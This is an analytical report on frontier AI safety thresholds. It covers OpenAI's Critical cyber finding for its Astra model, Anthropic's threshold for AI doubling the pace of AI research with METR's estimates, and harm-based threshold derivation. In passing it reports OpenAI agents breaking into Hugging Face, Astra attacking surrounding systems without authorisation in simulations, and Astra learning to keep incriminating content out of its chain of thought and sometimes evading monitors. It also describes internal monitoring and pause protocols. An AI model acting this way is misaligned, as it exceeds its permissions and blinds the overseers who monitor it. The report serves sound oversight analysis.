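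The line between High and Critical is also unclear. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". In September 2026 it described Critical as the ability to do much the same across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The levels differ in how many systems a model can break into and how much guidance it needs, but OpenAI hasn't quantified either.

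### From doubt to release in four weeks

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Anthropic had similarly been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a higher risk level. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

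On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a longer list of delays in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Its largest planned training run and a significant part of the other work on Astra were still on hold. It also said it would change the framework.

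The threshold does not explain all of this, because OpenAI later tied the two-week pause to the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in, but Astra was not involved.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The duty to halt development had no visible effect after the finding, because OpenAI had already chosen its safeguards. The doubt it announced on 7 August had a much larger effect than the finding.

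### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI based the finding on automated tests, trials supervised by its own experts, and tests by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all three.

The automated tests showed that Astra was far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they were a poor guide to whether it met the Critical threshold. Astra scored perfectly on a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra's training data included information about old flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it recalled.

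OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Both tests start from known flaws, but the threshold mainly concerns unknown ones.

The expert trials came closer to the definition. Staff asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong defences. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, although the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in the operating system and use it to gain full control of the machine.

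Irregular's results were more mixed. On its test of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Zero successes in seven attempts is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 35 percent, by the formula that toxicologists can use when no animal in a study falls ill.

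The evidence meets the definition only on a generous reading. OpenAI's own trials covered two hardened systems, which may not count as "many". If "hardened" meant what Irregular calls "fully hardened", the outside tests would count against the finding. OpenAI's summary of Astra's capabilities also omits the definition's phrase "of all severity levels" and its requirement that the systems be "critical".

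OpenAI publishes "indicative thresholds" for its biology tests, such as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The system card gives no such threshold for any of the cyber tests, although the framework calls for them in automated tests generally. The framework also allows for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The decision on Astra therefore relied mostly on expert judgement, both in the trials and in interpreting the definition.

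OpenAI at least erred on the side of caution. This was easier because it had already paid for the safeguards, so a finding of Critical added little expense.

Later evidence supports the finding. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated company network whose designers had planted no way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got through the network, AISI's hardest such test so far. The testers had switched off Astra's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

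### What the threshold changed

Security changed most clearly. After the July break-in, OpenAI began to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. Because of its doubts about Astra, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools inside the company. Automated monitors look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI had both a rule and a scare to justify that cost, and a company with neither would be unlikely to accept it for long.

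The Critical rating affected access less than the headlines suggested. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved organisations. According to the system card, when asked to write code that demonstrates a flaw, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks with its normal safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, were 5 and 90 percent, so the Critical threshold explains little of the gap between ordinary and approved users. The main changes were that the first group was smaller and the model refused more often. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent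 of requests and its predecessor 59 percent.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first announced its doubts. It acknowledges that it delayed parts of development and release, but outsiders don't know when it would otherwise have released the model, so they can't tell how long the delay was.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough

The second of OpenAI's two judgements on 1 September is easier to dispute. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. AISI also found before release that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time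 and did not test whether Astra could do so.

OpenAI argues in its defence that Astra is less inclined to misbehave. It recreated the conditions of the July break-in and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models when its cyber classifiers were off. The two results are compatible, since a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another, but AISI's result makes OpenAI's look like a narrow basis for confidence. OpenAI revised its system card six days after release to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

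Outsiders tested Astra's abilities and its conduct. Irregular's tests informed OpenAI's finding, while AISI's cyber results appeared three months after release. Neither organisation had a vote on whether Astra was Critical or whether its safeguards were sufficient.

### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI gives two main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that the document is old. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, and according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the text still dates from then, when many of its concerns were theoretical. The second is that the company wants the document to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release, and to take account of the environments in which models operate.

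The argument about scope is stronger. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so rules that reserve the strictest development safeguards for Critical models start too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The duty would depend on the kind of training rather than on a finding that a model had reached a capability threshold. That could be stricter than the current framework, though much would depend on who judged the documents and what happened if they were inadequate. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which falls short of a commitment.

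The framework's age is a weaker excuse. OpenAI had revised it in April 2025, when it wrote that it expected to revise it again before any model became Critical, and it had about six months' warning after its first High model. It could have written the Critical standard in that time, but instead it worked out the safeguards while preparing the model for sale, when a company is under the most pressure to find them sufficient. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue, so the company had a commercial interest in releasing the abilities that the threshold was meant to control.

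Others questioned whether OpenAI still had the staff to apply its rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. According to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. As a competitor, Anthropic has obvious reasons to say this, and a pause may equally mean that a company looked harder for problems.

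By late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November includes an update to its rules for how models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still has a section on tests for Critical cyber capability. The company has therefore kept using the old threshold while it drafts the new framework, which is better than dropping the threshold as soon as a model reached it. But customers and rivals cannot yet tell whether the next version will define Critical more clearly, raise the threshold so that models like Astra fall below it, or replace it with something else.

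## Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress

OpenAI defined its Critical threshold with words such as "many" and "hardened", but Anthropic chose a number for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet this threshold is for Anthropic's models to improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it was below a factor of 2. On 5 November METR put the factor at about 1.9, and on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The number made the disagreement easy to state but did little to resolve it, because the estimates are far too uncertain to distinguish 1.9 from 2 and Anthropic kept most of the best evidence secret.

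### What Anthropic counts as a doubling

The threshold is meant to catch a feedback loop. If AI helps to build better AI, and the better AI helps even more, abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them or design safeguards. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways of meeting the threshold in the policy that took effect in July 2026. One is a single model that could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress across models, and has four conditions:

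1. Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year.
2. It measures this against the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also against the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
4. If the trend continued, it would probably bring even greater acceleration.

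Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern what a model can do, but the pace of progress is a fact about a whole company, so no test of one model can measure it. The third condition also requires a judgement about causes, and its wording is again vague, so Anthropic has to decide what is "plausible" and how much is "substantial".

### Why doubling productivity is not enough

Anthropic distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling its researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress is much harder. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Faster research speeds up only the improvement in methods. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and having ideas faster doesn't give them more of it.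 Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the secret evidence.

Suppose better methods supply 60 percent of normal progress and growth in computing power supplies 40 percent. To double the total from 100 to 200 without extra computing power, researchers must raise their part from 60 to 160, or about 2.7 times. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the output of research rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work about seven times as fast. If AI multiplies their speed by *L*, the pace of progress rises by a factor of

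0.4 + 0.6 × √*L*

| Researchers work faster by a factor of | Progress is faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.5 |

Cotra herself estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast at first. She thinks the figure may have risen to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. These results depend heavily on the assumption that output rises with the square root of labour. If it rose only with the cube root, researchers would need to work 19 times as fast.

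Some of the most striking figures about Anthropic are therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, but writing code is only one part of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), staff said in informal emoji polls that October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a more modest example where engineers work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress speeds up by only 15 to 20 percent.

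### Just under two in August

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May of that year, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think the report established this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it automated the work completely. A threshold for the pace of progress covers that case, because a company can meet it while people still do much of the research.

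Anthropic updated the threshold before publishing its next *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In that report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the document, found that Anthropic was less confident in the rating than before, because models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests.

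METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible" that it had exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

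"Less than a factor of 2" was thus a defensible summary, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A sharp threshold encourages this kind of reporting because a company's duties depend only on which side of the threshold it is on, even though nobody could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03 with data like these.

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so a central estimate of 1.97 did not meet it. Anthropic's 2025 rule for weapons would have given a different result, because doubt was enough to trigger safeguards under that rule and 1.97 is close to 2.

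### METR's October estimate

METR published its review together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

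Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from an index called AECI. This is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 with their earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
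|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. It accounts only for the error in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include. It also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. An index has to place easy and hard tasks on one scale, and if it spaces the hard tasks farther apart, the newest models appear to have gained more. METR found that most of the other assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. Based on the benchmark scores alone, the pace may have barely changed or nearly tripled.

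METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would be evidence against a doubling.

Most of the METR team still settled on a factor of about 2, partly because of evidence they could not publish. Their judgement concerns "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that can be graded. Much of research isn't well specified, because scientists have to decide which questions are worth asking. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach perfect scores. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities were becoming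 harder to measure.

METR subjectively estimates that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is enough for Anthropic's policy, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, but it would not be enough if the policy required AI to double the pace by itself.

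In an interview with METR, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though some researchers saw early signs of this.

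### How the baseline moves the answer

The factor depends on the old pace as much as on the new one. dprkay (2026) redraws the graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and notes that the recent trend in METR's analysis is about 29 points a year on the index. A factor of 1.9 therefore implies a baseline of about 15.3 points a year, while a baseline of 14.5 would make the factor exactly 2. These baselines differ by less than a point a year, although a single new model can gain eight points.

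The new trend's start date matters even more when there are few models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, compares two starting points. If the new trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The baseline is almost the same in both cases, but the trend starting with Opus 4.6 covers only two months and is dominated by one large jump.

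Anthropic's policy requires that the trend be expected to bring still more acceleration. That would not be the case if Mythos Preview was a one-off success that gained Anthropic several months before the old pace resumed. The scores METR had for unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. There may also have been both a jump and a lasting change, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well.

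The hardest objection is that Anthropic's own AI may not have caused the doubling. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of comments that dates from 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That change came with reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited it to AI coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have doubled its pace by making the same advance a year later, with or without help from its own AI.

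METR partly agrees, and thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic wrote in August that it was fairly confident of this too. Both hold that AI has since become important in keeping up the faster pace. To support that claim, they need a reason to think that progress would have slowed without AI, as it might once researchers had made the easiest gains from a new technique. But OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 continued for some time without capable coding agents. According to Cotra, the passages that Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot tell how well METR answered this objection.

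METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. It covers March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow period for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which could be higher and would make the factor smaller. But AI was already increasing the output of Anthropic's engineers during 2025. If that help raised METR's baseline, a comparison with a period without it would make the factor larger. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the baseline period and publishing the scores for that period.

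### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

The finding itself appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, which Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, described as potentially the biggest ever. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on acceleration:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
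|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had in fact failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

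A company can face legal claims if it misleads investors about a serious risk, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate about a safety finding in a prospectus than in a voluntary policy. Investors also had a commercial interest in the finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. On that reading, the acceleration that triggers the safety threshold is also what the company hopes to sell.

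The day before the finding, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, saying that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold but was uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, which is the other way to meet the threshold. The card is consistent with the prospectus because the card assesses one model, while the prospectus describes the pace Anthropic expects across several. Suppose the released models had brought the pace to 1.8 times the baseline, and Anthropic expected two unfinished models to bring it to 2.3. No released model would have met the threshold, but Anthropic would expect a doubling, which is sufficient under the policy.

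Counting expectations makes sense because a trend becomes visible only after several models have appeared, and by then the company has already done the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted that it had missed one acceleration in this way. If it had to wait for proof, its safeguards could arrive a generation of models too late.

Expectations are much harder to check, though. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, so the public cannot compare the forecast with the threshold of 2 or find out later whether it was right. A company could also use its discretion over the forecast to delay a finding, for example by choosing a factor of 1.9.

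### What the number achieved

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its own findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast methods were improving, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

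Anthropic explained that the removed information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for applying its policy, acknowledged that the deletions made METR's work harder to check. He also called the details commercially sensitive. The safety argument for withholding information is stronger here than for most trade secrets, because a guide to faster AI research could worsen the problem that the threshold addresses. But the same information is also very valuable to competitors, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular deletion.

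A company can publish a ratio without publishing the methods behind it. The public learned from METR's figure of 1.97 how close Anthropic had come to the threshold in July, without rivals learning how Anthropic did it. Anthropic could presumably do the same for its forecast by stating the factor it expects, the date and the range of uncertainty.

The numerical threshold was most useful before the finding. Because the policy set a factor of 2, METR could use Anthropic's private figures to show that "less than 2" meant 1.97. If the threshold had been "significant acceleration", the two organisations could have disagreed without anyone knowing by how much. Outsiders could also test the public estimate with other baselines and groups of models. Using only METR's public report and the policy, Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

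A doubling has no special connection to danger. A company that improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before poses nearly the same risk as one that improves them 2.1 times as fast, and the estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to show whether it has passed 2. People could argue about a definite number, but Anthropic based its decision on a forecast that it did not publish.

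### What Anthropic has to do now

The policy's plans for this threshold mostly address the risk that people lose track of what happens inside Anthropic. The company warned investors that as AI takes over more of its work, people may find parts of that work difficult to understand and control. According to Zinner's list of the main measures, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have harmful aims, partly by examining their internal workings. Its risk reports should describe progress on this work and go to outside reviewers.

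Anthropic had finished one of the measures before it announced the finding. The goal was to have an internal method for getting around its safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its reward programmes. The goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so it does little to help the company see what its own AI researchers are doing.

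None of the measures is a pause. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Mowshowitz understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if others did too. This fits Anthropic's view that it would fall behind if it slowed alone, but it also means that the finding by itself need not slow development.

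In August, Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a leading developer crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, it would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met before it had observed a doubling. That is to its credit, although the decision was easier because the policy didn't require it to halt development. In the November prospectus, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and promised further reports.

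## Can a capability threshold be derived from expected harm?

One way to set a capability threshold is to decide how much expected harm is acceptable, then work backwards to the level of ability at which a model would cause more. Expected harm is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10 deaths. Anthropic did not choose its factor of 2 by estimating how much harm a faster pace of AI progress would cause, and OpenAI did not estimate how much harm would follow once a model could break into "many" hardened systems.

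In July 2026, a group of researchers tried to derive capability thresholds from expected harm. They proposed one for cyberattacks, but it does not follow from their harm estimate. They had too little evidence to set one for biological weapons, and for automated AI research they used the pace of progress instead of expected harm.

### What AI has in place of a dose

To limit a carcinogen, a regulator needs a measured dose, a curve that relates dose to risk, and an acceptable level of risk. OSHA had all three for benzene in 1987. AI developers have a partial substitute for each.

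| What regulators use | Nearest counterpart in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Score on a test of dangerous abilities, and the number of people with access | A stable unit, since the same model scores higher with more computing power |
| Dose-response curve | Risk model that links abilities to attacks and attacks to harm | Records that show both how much AI helped and how much harm followed |
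| Accepted level of risk | Risk threshold | An agreed limit that includes a probability |

The most serious gap is the lack of a curve relating test scores to harm. Toxicologists can't observe a one-in-a-million risk either, but they can give animals a dose large enough to cause tumours and extrapolate down. AI developers have plenty of test scores but no catastrophes to compare them with. An uplift trial covers only part of an attack and leaves the rest to judgement.

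### Working backwards from a limit

Koessler and colleagues set out the basic method in 2024:

1. A regulator or company sets a risk threshold. It might say, for example, that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in a million.
2. Analysts build risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm. They can start with a few important scenarios.
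3. The analysts find the abilities at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability threshold.

The main attraction of deriving thresholds from expected harm is consistency. If a company sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately, it may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. A common limit in deaths or dollars would expose the difference. It would also leave companies free to find cheaper safeguards, as long as the risk stayed below the limit.

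But Koessler and colleagues thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable to determine capability thresholds, and recommended using them as one consideration among several. A company could keep a threshold that was too lax by its own estimates if the capability had large benefits, or if the company had good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it gives companies back much of the discretion that the method was meant to remove.

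### Limits from nuclear power, aviation and shipping

AI developers could borrow an accepted level of risk from another industry. Most regulators seem to have done this, according to Koessler and colleagues, and many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. A developer copying one of these limits would have to choose from a 100,000-fold range.

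Some of these limits also restrict large accidents more than a cap on expected harm would. Dutch nuclear regulators accept an accident that kills 10 people at a probability of one in 100,000 per year, but one that kills 1,000 only at one in a billion. A limit based only on expected deaths would allow the larger accident to be 100 times as likely as the Dutch limit does. An AI threshold based on expected harm would need a similar adjustment if people consider one enormous disaster worse than many small ones that do the same total harm.

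The number also depends on what the limit covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, of 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. AI policies would have to specify whether a limit covers one company or all of them, and one type of harm or several. If ten developers were each allowed to add a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about one in 1,000.

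Few regulators have derived their limits from costs and benefits, but shipping regulators have. They took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships. They measured benefits by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because revenue misses much of the value of things like scientific discoveries.

The closest precedent for Koessler and colleagues' proposal is how American nuclear regulators use safety goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements, much as a risk threshold would help to set a capability threshold for every model. Aviation regulators can rely more directly on numbers because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Their limit of one catastrophic failure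 per billion flight-hours would be of little use without data on how often parts fail.

### Multiplying three uncertain numbers

The simplest estimate of expected harm multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose a model makes possible a kind of attack that nobody could attempt before, and analysts can estimate each factor only to within a factor of ten:

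| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $1 billion |

The product varies by a factor of 1,000. If the limit were $100 million a year, the model could be anywhere from a hundredth of the limit to ten times the limit.

The extremes are unlikely to occur together if the errors are unrelated. If each tenfold range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the product spans a factor of about 54. But the errors may well be related, since an analyst who overestimates how capable attackers are will probably overestimate how often they try and how often they succeed.

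To get a capability threshold, analysts would start with a limit on expected harm and solve for the success rate. With a limit of $100 million a year and the same ranges for attempts and damage, the highest acceptable success rate is between 0.1 and 10 percent. A developer would not know whether to act when a model gave attackers a one-in-1,000 chance of success or wait until it gave them a one-in-ten chance.

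### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used the same three factors to look for minimum thresholds that all developers could share and outsiders could check. For each kind of attack, they estimated how much harm AI would add to what would have happened anyway. They multiplied the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model: 1 if anyone can use it through an online interface, 2 if anyone can download it, and close to zero if only the developer's staff can use it.

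The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this sum among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For ransomware attacks on large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more (10 percent) with it. It also assumes that 60 percent of the extra attempts succeed and that each success causes $4 million in damage. This gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion.

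| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of damage California's Senate Bill 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. For a model this capable to stay below that amount, its safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of what it would be with open online access. Anterola and colleagues offer this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any company achieves it.

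The estimate is useful because it shows what a company would have to measure, but its numbers are poorly supported. Anterola and colleagues chose the release factors without data. They also had two figures for the success rate of attacks on large companies. Their 60 percent figure comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs. Multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack gave 8.4 percent, and they did not explain the sevenfold difference.

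Leaving out AI's help to defenders makes the total too high. That help may be greatest against phishing and other common attacks, which account for 73 percent of the total, but the remaining $18 billion is still far above $1 billion. The estimate also counts only extra attempts and assumes that existing criminals do no better than before, which makes the total too low. If AI also raised the success rate of the 80 million phishing attempts in the baseline from 10 to 12 percent, at $10,000 per success, that would add $16 billion.

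The choice of $1 billion is a bigger problem. California's figure is for a single disaster, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference point. So nobody has supplied the accepted level of risk needed to derive a threshold.

### The cyber threshold they proposed

Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards start once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time. Testers would fix the number of runs and give the model a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. Models do better with more tokens, so one that fails every run at 100 million might succeed with a larger budget.

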